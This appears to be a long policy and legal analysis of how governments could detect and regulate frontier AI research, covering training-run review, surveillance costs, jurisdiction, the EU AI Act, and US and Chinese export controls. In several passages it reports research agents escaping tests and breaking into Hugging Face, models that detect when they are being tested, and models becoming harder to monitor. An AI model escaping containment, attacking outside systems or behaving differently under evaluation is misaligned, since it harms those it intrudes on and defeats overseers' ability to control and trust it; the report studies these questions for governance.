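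### Checking large training runs for unfamiliar methods

A group that invents a method on a few hidden chips will eventually want to use it in a large training run. If the authority monitors all large clusters, it can look for the method there. Developers would submit the code for each run, and a reviewer, probably an AI system, would compare it with methods known before the restrictions began. If the code contained something new and relevant to frontier AI, the authority could stop the run and ask where the method came from.

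This may be the best way to address small experiments, because the authority doesn't need to find the hidden chips. It would keep new methods off the largest machines, where some of those methods bring most of their benefit. It also fits the whitelist in the MIRI draft. But it needs development and does nothing about a run in a secret data centre.

Better training data is harder to spot than a new algorithm. Patel and Han found that data contributed more than model design to past gains in small models, so a reviewer who read only the code could miss the larger share of progress. Scher suggests reviewing the data too, but methods for proving which data a developer used are not ready.

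The authority could also test finished models. If compute and methods were supposed to stay fixed, an unexplained jump in capability would suggest that someone had broken a rule. But a test score alone is weak evidence, because nobody can precisely predict a model's capability from its compute and data, and some models can detect when they are being tested.

### When AI does the research

Most tools for finding covert projects rely on people. A secret laboratory now needs experts as well as chips, and any of those experts might talk, take a strange job or fail to explain a gap in their career. If AI can do the research, the laboratory needs only chips and perhaps a few technicians. It would then have hardly any insiders to report it, and insiders made up at least 90% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample.

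The authority would then have to monitor what people ask models to do and what the models produce. Several companies already scan this traffic for requests about biological weapons. Scher thinks scanning for AI research as well would be fairly easy, but proving to outsiders that the scan covers everything would be hard. Users might also disguise the work as something harmless. Someone also has to act on the alerts, which OpenAI's staff did not do before the Hugging Face break-in.

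One advantage of monitoring software rather than people is that a model has no privacy to violate. The authority could require the few companies that run the best research models to log and scan all research use, but this would stop working once such a model leaked. According to Barnett, the weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive.

Scher also suggests making chips that run only approved models. Film and music companies tried something similar with copy protection, and people kept breaking it. Approval would also require evidence that a model can't do restricted research, which no current test can provide. It would be easier to keep models that can do this research from spreading, so a government that may want to restrict research later has good reason to require strong security for their weights now.

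### False alarms and the cost to scientists

Suppose an authority monitors 20,000 researchers, of whom 20 are breaking the rule. Its screening flags 90% of violators and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 18 violators and about 200 innocent people, so only about one in twelve of those flagged would be guilty. These accuracy rates are hypothetical, and real screening would probably be less accurate.

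Repeating the screening every year would make this worse. If the errors were independent from year to year, nearly 1,000 innocent people would be flagged at least once in five years. Better deterrence would also make each alarm less likely to be correct. With two violators instead of 20, the authority would still flag about 200 innocent people but only one or two violators.

A second check of the same accuracy would reduce the 200 to about two and still catch 16 of the 20 violators. But these figures assume that the two checks are independent, and often they would not be. Both might wrongly flag someone who moves between jobs, works on unusual ideas and has relatives abroad.

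False suspicion can do serious harm. In 2021, during a US campaign against Chinese espionage called the China Initiative, federal agents arrested the MIT engineer Gang Chen for allegedly hiding ties to China from a funding agency. Prosecutors dropped the case a year later. A rule on AI research would affect many scientists working outside their country of birth, and some might leave the field or move somewhere with less surveillance. If they were safety researchers, the rule would drive away some of the people most needed to achieve its aim.

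Some of the mechanisms would be intrusive even if they worked without error. Scher's list includes monitoring software on work computers, secure offices without personal phones, and undercover officers who offer researchers illegal work. Scher warns that governments could use these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. For example, a government could classify a critic's project as restricted and search their files. Inspectors might also leak trade secrets, especially if they came from a rival country or hoped to work for a rival company.

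These dangers are a reason to start with the least intrusive tools. Whistleblower channels require no surveillance of people who have done nothing suspicious. Code review and checks on training runs apply to companies, which have lawyers and weaker claims to privacy. Monitoring individual researchers should come last. The law could require a judge's approval before any search, ban penalties based only on an automated alarm, and give people a quick way to clear their names. An authority that accepted these limits would miss some small experiments, but it would miss many of them even without the limits.

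## Testing whether a law reaches research abroad

International law gives states much more freedom to apply their rules to research abroad than to enforce them there. In the standard case, decided in 1927, a French steamer called the *Lotus* had hit a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing eight people. When the *Lotus* reached Istanbul, Turkey prosecuted the French officer who had been on watch. The Permanent Court of International Justice allowed the prosecution. It held that a state may apply its laws to events outside its territory unless a rule forbids it, but may not exercise its power inside another state without permission. Turkey could try the officer because he had sailed into its port.

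Most lawyers now think that the court gave states too much freedom to apply their laws abroad, and that a state needs a real connection to the conduct it regulates.

### Connections that can justify a rule

Five kinds of connection matter for AI research:

- Territory: a state can regulate research inside its borders, whoever does it. If engineers in Toronto train a model on servers in Dublin, both Canada and Ireland have a claim, and so does the EU.
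- Nationality: a state can regulate what its citizens and companies do abroad. A foreign subsidiary usually has the nationality of the country where it is incorporated, so a careful drafter also covers companies that a national controls.
- Effects: a state can regulate conduct abroad that causes harm at home. In 1945 an American appeals court applied antitrust law to foreign aluminium producers because they had agreed to limit production in a way meant to affect American imports. The EU's Court of Justice accepts a similar ground in competition cases if the effects in the EU are foreseeable, immediate and substantial.
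- Protection of the state: a state can punish foreigners abroad for acts against its basic functions, such as forging its currency or spying on it, even before they do any damage.
- Market access: a state can set conditions for selling on its territory, including conditions on how the seller made the product. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts evidence from an overseas drug trial only if the trial met standards of good clinical practice and officials can, if necessary, check the data on site.

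Jurisdiction based on effects suits short-term risk better than long-term risk. If a model being tested in California breaks into a company's computers in Paris, the damage is immediate and investigators can trace it. A court that required immediate effects would reject a case against a university in Singapore for publishing a better optimiser, because any harm would come later.

Protection of the state could fill this gap, because this ground for jurisdiction does not require harm to have already happened. A government that thought superintelligence threatened its survival would surely invoke it. But the accepted examples are narrow. If a state could regulate any foreign research that might one day endanger it, China could do so to laboratories in California.

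Market access causes fewer disputes because the foreign company can refuse the conditions and give up the market. It is also the connection that lets a regulator ask about work done long before the sale, as the drug trials show. But it gives the regulator no power over a developer that sells nothing in that market, such as a state programme or a company that keeps its best model for itself.

### Why enforcement stops sooner

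Harry Blackmer, an American oil executive, moved to Paris in the 1920s and ignored summonses to testify at trials in the United States. In 1932 the Supreme Court upheld $60,000 in fines against him. The summonses were valid because he was a US citizen, but the government could collect the fines only because he still had property in the United States.

If a lab has no property, staff or customers in a regulator's territory, the regulator has to ask the lab's home state for help. It cannot simply send inspectors. Switzerland, for example, makes it a crime to carry out official acts for a foreign state on Swiss soil without permission, so an inspector who questioned researchers in Zurich without it could be imprisoned. Courts also generally refuse to collect another country's fines. Criminal charges are also hard to enforce if the suspects stay in their home country. In 2014 the United States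 charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and China did not hand them over.

European regulators had the same trouble with Clearview AI, an American company that built a facial recognition service from billions of photographs collected online. France's data protection authority fined it €20 million in 2022 and another €5.2 million in 2023 for not complying. Clearview had no office in the EU and argued that EU privacy law did not apply to it. When the Dutch authority added a fine of €30.5 million in 2024, it said it was also investigating whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable. Personal liability could put pressure on directors who may want to travel to Europe, even if their company has no assets there to seize.

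Regulators could examine Clearview's public product, but a foreign laboratory that only does research may leave them with no product, no assets to seize and no way to check what it tells them.

### When American law stops at the border

Congress can regulate conduct abroad, but judges presume that when a statute "gives no clear indication of an extraterritorial application, it has none," as the Supreme Court put it in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010). In that case, Australian investors who had bought the bank's shares in Australia accused its Florida subsidiary of falsifying figures. The Court rejected the suit, although part of the alleged deception took place in Florida, because the securities law in question covered only domestic transactions.

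*RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016) turned this into a two-step test. A court first asks whether the statute clearly applies abroad. If it doesn't, the court asks what conduct the statute focuses on and whether that conduct took place in the United States.

Suppose Congress banned training runs above 10^26 FLOP without a licence and did not say where the ban applied. A French company that trained a model in France would almost certainly be free to continue. If engineers in London started a run on chips in Texas, the ban would probably apply, because the training would happen in Texas. If engineers in San Francisco directed a run on chips in Norway, a court could decide either way. A drafter can settle this in one sentence by covering anyone who directs a run from the United States or uses chips there.

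*RJR Nabisco* is also relevant to liability clauses. The European Community and 26 of its member states sued the tobacco company in New York over an alleged money-laundering scheme. The Court accepted that the American racketeering law covered some foreign crimes, but held that private plaintiffs could sue under it only for injuries suffered in the United States. Unless the final version of the SAFE AI Act's liability clause mentions injuries abroad, a French hospital might be unable to sue under it if an American developer's agent disabled the hospital's computers.

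Congress can quickly close gaps in a law's reach abroad when it wants to. Within a month of *Morrison*, it let the government bring securities fraud cases over foreign conduct with a foreseeable and substantial effect in the United States. A rule on AI research could copy that wording, though it would work better for an escaped model than for a new training method.

#### State laws

American states face a further limit, because the Constitution restricts their power over business in other states. In the leading case, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law that bans the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens, wherever the farm is. California imports nearly all its pork, and producers argued that the state was in effect regulating farms in Iowa. All nine justices rejected a general rule against state laws that have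 the practical effect of controlling business elsewhere, but four would have let the producers try to prove that this law was too burdensome.

California's pork law regulates how farmers raise pigs by controlling the sale of pork, and a state could regulate AI research the same way. It could forbid the sale of a model unless the developer had guarded the weights and monitored the tests while building it. If California did this, a Texas developer would have to follow California's rules in Texas or give up its Californian customers.

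SB 53's reporting duties instead depend on whether a developer has trained or started to train a frontier model, not on whether it sells one in California. This makes little difference for OpenAI and Anthropic, which both have their headquarters in San Francisco. But a Texas company with no staff or customers in California could object that the state was regulating it directly despite having no connection to it, and *Ross* did not rule out that objection. A Californian court would probably avoid the constitutional problem by reading SB 53 narrowly, since Californian judges also presume that state laws don't apply outside the state. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in 2025, was less open to this objection because it covered only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

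Research in another country is harder for a U.S. state to regulate than research in another state. Courts review state laws more strictly when they affect foreign trade, because the United States is supposed to have a single trade policy. A Chinese developer could argue that California's demand for quarterly summaries of its internal risks interferes with diplomacy. It could also ignore the demand, and the attorney general could do little unless the company had assets or paying customers in the United States. Even a sales ban like California's on pork would be weak against a developer that publishes its weights for free, since anyone in California could download them from a server elsewhere.

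### Does the EU AI Act cover tests in American laboratories?

The EU's AI Act applies to foreign companies mainly through market access. Article 2 defines its scope and contains both research exemptions.

| Clause | Key words | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2(1)(a) | Providers based anywhere, if they are "placing on the market or putting into service" a system in the EU, or placing a general-purpose model on its market | Covered |
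| 2(1)(b) | "Deployers of AI systems" established or "located within the Union" | Covered |
| 2(1)(c) | Foreign providers and deployers, "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union" | Covered |
| 2(6) | Systems and models that a developer builds and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development" | Exempt |
| 2(8) | "Any research, testing or development activity" on systems or models before they are "placed on the market or put into service" | Exempt |

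A provider develops a system or model and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, while a deployer uses a system. The model is the trained network, and a system also includes the software that lets the model act, such as the tools that turn it into a coding agent.

Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act seems to exempt tests of an unreleased model, because they take place before the model goes on the market. The Commission could still argue that the model was already in service inside the company, or that the duties on a model sold in the EU also cover its development.

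#### The case for covering internal use

Pistillo, who works for the testing organisation Apollo Research, says it is an open question whether the law covers internal deployment, and gives four possible arguments that it does. For example, an American developer's staff, some of them in Dublin, might use its unreleased coding agent every day.

- The developer has put the agent into service. Article 3(11) defines this to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union", and the Dublin staff are using it there. White & Case (2024) also list supply for a provider's own use in the EU among the things that bring it within the Act.
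- The developer has placed the agent on the market. This requires a "commercial activity", which the EU's guide to product rules explains as supplying goods in a business-related context. Commission guidelines also give a model used for internal processes as one example.
- The Dublin staff, or the company through them, are deployers located in the EU. It doesn't matter where the developer built the agent.
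- The agent runs only in San Francisco, but staff in Dublin use the research results it produces.

The argument about "putting into service" is the most natural of the four. Pistillo himself doubts the argument about "placing on the market", which stretches the phrase's ordinary meaning and leaves little difference between it and "putting into service". The argument about output reaches furthest, perhaps too far. If it is taken literally, one email to Dublin containing code the agent wrote could bring the agent under the Act.

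None of these readings covers an agent if only staff in San Francisco use it and its output stays there. Covering an agent as a system also wouldn't achieve much by itself, because the Act's heavier duties on systems concern uses such as hiring, credit and policing, and few duties would usually apply to a coding agent. The rules on catastrophic risk apply to general-purpose models, so the Commission would also have to show that the Act covers the model inside the agent.

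#### The case against

Article 2(1)(a) of the EU AI Act covers AI systems that a provider puts on the market or into service, but it covers general-purpose models only when the provider puts them on the market. The definition in Article 3(63) also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. On a plain reading, a developer can use an unreleased model internally for as long as it likes.

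Pistillo answers with Recital 97, part of the Act's introductory text. Under this recital, a model counts as placed on the market once a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service. A developer that wants a model to write code or run experiments must connect it to tools, which makes it part of a system. He adds that the opposite reading would be strange, because the Act would cover weaker internal systems and miss the most capable ones.

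This answer has two weak points. A recital can help a court interpret an article but can't override it. Recital 97 also has an exception for purely internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A model that writes the training code for next year's product may well be essential to that product, but the developer could argue that it would have built the product without the model, only more slowly.

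The exemption in Article 2(6) applies only if scientific research is the sole purpose of both building and using the system or model, so a general model that a sales team also uses would not qualify. The Act separates scientific research from "product-oriented" research without defining either. Pistillo borrows definitions from the EU's chemicals law, which treats work as scientific if it takes place under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, and as product-oriented if it aims to develop a product or improve production.

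On that comparison, the exemption would cover a small model trained to deceive so that researchers could study deception, but not work on making better use of chips in training. This is a good result for safety research, but size is a poor test of whether research is scientific, since the Large Hadron Collider is enormous and has no product. A developer would prefer EU privacy law's definition of scientific research, which includes technological development and privately funded research. Purpose is also hard to determine when an AI system invents a new way of learning in a pure research project and the company adopts it a year later.

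Article 2(8) also raises the question of when testing ends. Pistillo thinks the exemption covers only the time before any deployment, including internal deployment. Claude Mythos Preview went into internal use weeks before its first outside partners got access. On this reading, the exemption could have ended when internal use began, if some of the staff using the model worked in the EU. But the European Commission's guidance page *Scope and objectives* describes the exempt work as taking place before a system or model "is released on the market", which is closer to what people usually mean by a launch. A company could fairly say it had relied on this description.

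Bizzaro and Napolitano (2025) say in *Balancing Innovation and Regulation* that the exemption ends when someone uses a system in a real environment with real data. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were in a real environment, but no person had decided to use them there. The Act also excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption. It defines this as a temporary test outside the laboratory to gather data and check that a system meets the rules, which does not describe an accidental escape.

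Bizzaro and Napolitano complain that these unclear boundaries may push research out of the EU. But moving a test from Paris to California would probably not help a company that sells in Europe, because Article 55 suggests that the Act also covers how the company developed the model.

#### Duties that cover a model's whole life

This argument does not depend on treating internal use as release. It starts from a model that customers in the EU can already buy:

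1. A company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market is a provider, even if it did all the work in California.
2. If training took more than 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that the model has systemic risk, its term for risks large enough to affect the whole EU market.
3. Article 55 then requires the provider to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of the model. It also requires good cybersecurity and reports of serious incidents.
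4. The Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies can follow to show compliance, asks for these measures "along the entire model lifecycle", including development before release. Signatories also promise to continue development only if they judge the risks acceptable.

OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the Code in 2025. A company that doesn't sign still has to meet Article 55 in some other way.

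A defence lawyer would answer that the Act does not apply to testing before release, so a careless test cannot violate it. On this view, Article 55 requires a provider to look for faults that development has left in the finished model, but does not regulate how the provider runs its tests. The Commission can reply that some risks from development, such as the theft of weights during training, must be addressed before release. The text supports both readings, but the argument from Article 55 seems stronger than the one about internal use, because it relies on the word "development" in a binding article rather than on a chain of definitions and a recital.

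Even if the Commission is right, the duty covers only part of AI research. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model's life begins with the large pre-training run, which leaves out the small experiments in which researchers invent new methods. Later versions from the same run count as the same model. The duty would therefore cover an unreleased version of a commercial model, but not a research model that the company trained in a separate run and never sold.

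That distinction could decide the OpenAI case. Most of the attack on Hugging Face came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. If that model shared a pre-training run with a model on sale in Europe, the Commission has a reasonable argument that the law applies. Otherwise, the Commission would have to rely on internal use or on the effects of the escape.

The duty may also start too late. A company that has not yet decided whether to sell a model in the EU may not count as its provider, so the Commission might have no power over a dangerous test while it is happening. If the company later sells the model there, the Commission can ask how it managed the risks. A company that plans a European launch therefore has good reason to follow the rules from the beginning, since it cannot monitor a test after the test has finished.

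### The EU inquiries

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions under Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies received requests, some of which concerned copyright. In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among the recipients.

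*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the safety questions cover outside evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient.

The Commission has since asked for more information, according to a report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It wants to know how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU and how the two companies have changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. These are unusually direct questions about the work of American laboratories, given that the law supposedly leaves research alone.

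Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays the main legal objection, which Euronews had reported. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said that the Act clearly does not cover development and testing, and that its drafters had not foreseen agents escaping from tests. He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company had put an agent into service when the agent escaped during development.

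An anonymous Commission official partly agreed. "We won't enforce in the testing phase," the official told Euronews, but the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison does not fit the text very well, though it is easy to understand. It relies on effects in the EU, and Article 2 has no general clause on effects. The nearest clause covers output used in the EU, but it would be odd to call the victim of a break-in a user of the attacker's output. The official's position is also narrower than the argument from Article 55, because if the Act applies only after an escape, a company that runs unsafe tests breaks no rule as long as nothing escapes.

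A case based on Article 55 looks more likely to succeed. Stanciuc cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. As of 6 December, it had not announced a formal investigation, and no court had ruled on how far the Act covers testing.

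#### What the Commission can do

Freshfields notes that only the Commission, not the member states, enforces the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand information, test a model, order the provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw the model from the EU market. Officials can do all of this from Brussels, for example by testing the model over the internet. The Act therefore avoids much of the usual difficulty of enforcing a law abroad, as long as the company wants to keep its European customers.

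The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, on ai-act-law.eu, requires the Commission to show that the provider acted "intentionally or negligently". The negligence standard is useful because it can cover break-ins that nobody intended. The Commission can also fine a provider for misleading answers or for refusing access to a model, so a company that misled it about a test could face a fine even if the test itself was lawful.

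For the imaginary frontier company with $30 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $900 million, compared with $1 million for one violation of SB 53. An EU ban on its models could cost it even more, $7.5 billion a year if a quarter of its revenue came from the EU. A rich laboratory with no revenue could be fined at most €15 million and would have no sales to lose.

These powers are less effective for finding facts. The Commission can't search an office in San Francisco without American help, so it depends heavily on what the company tells it. Uuk reports that European civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell have asked the EU to build its own capacity to check such claims. Whistleblowers could help, and the AI Office has opened a channel for them.

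### Three laboratories outside the EU

Suppose three American laboratories each train and test a frontier model. The first sells its models in the EU. The second has 40 researchers in Dublin but no European customers, and the third has no link to the EU.

| What the Act covers | Sells in the EU | Has only staff in the EU | Has no EU link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small experiments on methods | No | No | No |
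| Training and testing a full model | Probably, if it sells that model in the EU | No, unless staff in the EU are already using the model | No |
| Internal use of an unreleased model | Arguably, if staff in the EU use it or its output | Arguably | No |
| An escape that harms a European company | Probably, if it sells that model in the EU | Arguably | Doubtful |
| Strongest sanction | Removal from the EU market | A fine | None in practice |

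The Act already works as a limited research rule for a laboratory that sells in the EU. The Commission can ask how the laboratory contained its tests, guarded its weights and decided that the risks were acceptable, and can threaten its sales if the answers are poor. The laboratory can avoid most of this scrutiny by keeping its strongest model out of the EU and selling an older one there. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its models from the EU and blamed uncertainty about regulation. If a developer did this with a model that automates research, Europeans would lose access to the model without becoming much safer from it.

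In the case of the laboratory with staff in Dublin, the Commission could easily collect a fine, because the company has an office and a bank account in the EU, but it might not have a valid rule to enforce. It would have to persuade a court that using a model internally puts the agent built on it into service, and that the model then counts as being on the market. If it succeeded, the company could cut off the 40 Dublin researchers from the model or move them to London, and the tests in California would continue as before.

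The Act gives the Commission no practical power over the laboratory without any EU link. If one of the laboratory's AI agents broke into a hospital in Lyon, French prosecutors could open a hacking case, but they would need American help and might find that nobody had intended the attack. If the laboratory published a method that made training ten times cheaper, anyone in Europe could download it the same day, and neither they nor the laboratory would have broken the Act.

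## Using chips, cloud access, money and people to reach research abroad

A European regulator has no practical power over a laboratory with no staff, customers or property in Europe. But a state may have power over the companies that sell chips to such a laboratory, rent it a data centre or invest in it. By restricting what those companies provide, the state can affect the laboratory's research while enforcing its rules only against companies it can punish. The United States has restricted Chinese AI developers this way since 2022, and China is now drafting its own controls.

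### Chips

On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export licensing agency, introduced controls on advanced computing chips and the computers that contain them (BIS, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2023). These controls clearly bind a seller in California, but most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan.

BIS reaches those factories through the foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to an item made abroad if specified American technology or software went into making the item or the factory's main equipment. Compute Law Blog gives the example of a chip that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes with American design software for a customer in China. TSMC needs an American licence, and complies because it could not easily replace its American equipment, software and customers. BIS used the same approach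 for chipmaking equipment in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024).

Other states have not always accepted such claims. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies that used American technology from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. France ordered the French subsidiary of Dresser, an American company, to deliver its compressors anyway, and the administration dropped the restrictions within five months. The chip controls have lasted longer, partly because Japan and the Netherlands, which make much of the equipment needed to produce chips, adopted similar ones.

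US controls on chip exports depend on the buyer's ownership as well as its location. In guidance of 31 May, BIS (2026) said that exporters need a licence to supply any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, wherever the chips go. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, this requirement dates from November 2023. Some exporters may have overlooked it after BIS stopped enforcing a different chip rule in 2025. Quartz (2026) reports that Chinese AI companies may have bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia.

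Smugglers use shell companies and false labels. In December 2025 US prosecutors described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, some of them relabelled with an invented brand name. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were H100s in one place, running at 40% of their rated speed, they could perform about 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. Smuggled chips are probably too scattered to be used together like this, but eight of them are enough for many experiments.

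### Rented computing power

A Chinese developer could also rent chips in another country, so that they never entered China or belonged to a Chinese company. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, targets this practice. (Following an executive order, the rule calls artificial intelligence "super intelligence", which could confuse anyone comparing it with the MIRI draft.) It does not forbid the Chinese developer to do anything. Instead, it regulates what happens to the chips:

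1. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to supply significant computing power to companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent. The rule also covers companies from other countries under a US arms embargo.
2. If the data centre takes on such customers later, its owner or operator needs a licence then.
3. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face future export restrictions.
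4. BIS decides each application case by case.

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter files reports.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s.

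At 40% of their rated speed, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP. They could match the training compute of DeepSeek-V3, about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, in just under four months, or run 95 separate eight-chip experiments at once. The rule therefore seriously hinders a frontier training run but barely affects early research on methods.

A developer might try to stay under the threshold by renting from several data centres. BIS adds together data centres that share work over a network, so splitting up one large training run would be riskier than splitting up many unrelated experiments. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers. Unless the operator checks, a customer could book chips for recommendations and use the chips to train a language model. Operators must at least investigate their customers' direct and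 indirect owners.

### Money

Since January 2025 a US Treasury rule has restricted American investment in Chinese companies that develop AI. It uses compute thresholds:

- Americans may not invest in a company developing a system trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, or more than 10^24 if the training data are mainly biological sequences. They may not invest in a developer of AI for military use, whatever the compute.
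- They must notify the Treasury if the system takes more than 10^23 FLOP.

Congress put the programme into statute in December 2025 and gave the Treasury 450 days, until March 2027, to write new regulations. The existing rule stays in force until the new regulations replace it.

This rule is easy to enforce because it applies to American investors, including funds and companies they control abroad. But it does little to restrict research on methods. A Chinese start-up that invents training techniques on eight chips could accept unlimited American investment. In 2025 the venture firm Benchmark invested in Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders whose agent ran on other companies' models. The Treasury asked about the investment, but Benchmark's lawyers had reportedly concluded that the rule did not cover a company that trained no model of its own. The rule also exempts most purchases of publicly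 traded shares.

Chinese developers can often do without American investors. DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, and Sanderson and colleagues quote its chief executive as saying "Money has never been the problem for us" and blaming the ban on advanced chips instead. An investment ban would matter more to a small foreign laboratory that needed billions of dollars before it could sell anything.

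### People and unpublished knowledge

If a company shares controlled technology with a foreign employee in the United States, American law can treat this as an export to that person's country, even if it happens in conversation. Lawyers call this a "deemed export". The rule does not apply to permanent residents or refugees. The company may need a licence before a Chinese engineer can open a file that an American colleague can read without one.

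This matters only if the technology is on the control list, and most training methods are not. BIS created the closest entry in January 2025 (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, 2025). It covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. BIS never enforced it, and the November 2026 rule deleted it. The government can still act on a single model, as it did with one of Anthropic's in June 2026.

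Even a longer list would leave out most academic work, because export law has broad exclusions for anything already published and for fundamental research. Fundamental research means work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and have not agreed to keep secret. A professor who intends to publish a better optimiser can therefore discuss it with a doctoral student from any country, but a company that wants to keep the same optimiser as a trade secret cannot use the fundamental research exclusion.

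These exclusions spare universities from vetting students by nationality and help the government avoid the kind of constitutional challenges it faced over export controls on cryptography. But they also exempt the methods that spread most easily, which limits how much the controls can reduce long-term risk. They may even encourage publication, since publishing a method frees it from control.

The United States also restricts what Americans may do for foreign companies. Under the October 2022 rules, American citizens, permanent residents and companies need a licence to support advanced chipmaking in China, even if they supply only their labour. The Dutch equipment maker ASML soon told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* notes that BIS refined this restriction a year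 later.

A similar rule could forbid Americans to help foreign laboratories train frontier models. The government would probably need a new law, because the main export statute lets it control such help only for certain purposes, including nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles and military intelligence. The rule also wouldn't cover most of the people doing the research. Researchers at the Hoover Institution found that more than half of the DeepSeek authors they could trace had never studied or worked outside China.

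### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and science ministry proposed export controls on 40 technologies. According to MOFCOM's *Announcement No. 48* (2026), 23 of them concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters, while 12 concern solar power and five concern biomedicine. The public could comment until 15 November.

China's draft would ban the export of 14 of the 40 technologies and require a licence for the other 26. The 14 include the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data and AI that generates and mutates malicious code, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Exporting AI that helps people find software flaws would require a licence.

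Like American law, the draft does not cover technology already published in papers or open-source releases. In a published interview, the commerce ministry's spokesperson said companies would get automatic licences to release AI technology as open source or to do joint research abroad. Foreign customers could keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces without a licence, but installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register before they export a listed technology, and selling a company that owns such technology to a foreign buyer also counts as an export.

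The spokesperson gave reasons that a safety researcher would recognise, including the danger that terrorists or criminals could get AI for writing malicious code, and the need to keep AI under human control. A ban on exporting that technology addresses a dangerous capability more directly than a limit on chips does. But the same list includes solar panel manufacturing, which suggests that China also wants to protect its industries. The controls apply only to transfers abroad, so a Chinese laboratory may still develop any of the 23 technologies at home.

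### Effects on Chinese developers

The cloud rule has been in force for less than three weeks, so most of the evidence about it is forecasts. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with Moonshot, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, who said it expects the usual six months between its major releases to become 12 months or more if it loses all overseas computing power. Radar Digital's *TSMC and Samsung restrict chips to China; Moonshot cancels US$ 150 million* (2026) reports that Moonshot has dropped a $150 million contract for Nvidia chips in Indonesia, and that Tencent expects a delay to its next model. At the late-November rental price of $7.19 an hour per chip, $150 million would rent about 2,400 of those chips for a year, several times the rule's threshold.

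Chinese developers have followed closely behind American ones despite the controls. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, studied models whose weights anyone can download, which include the leading Chinese ones. For each model, he measured the time from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a combined index of tests to when the open model's weights became public.

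| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta, United States | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek, China | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot, China | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot, China | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon, United States | 175 |

By 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, because a published model doesn't change as time passes. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete, and estimated that open models lagged closed ones by about 4.4 months. It also found that this task length doubled every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, so the open models were catching up.

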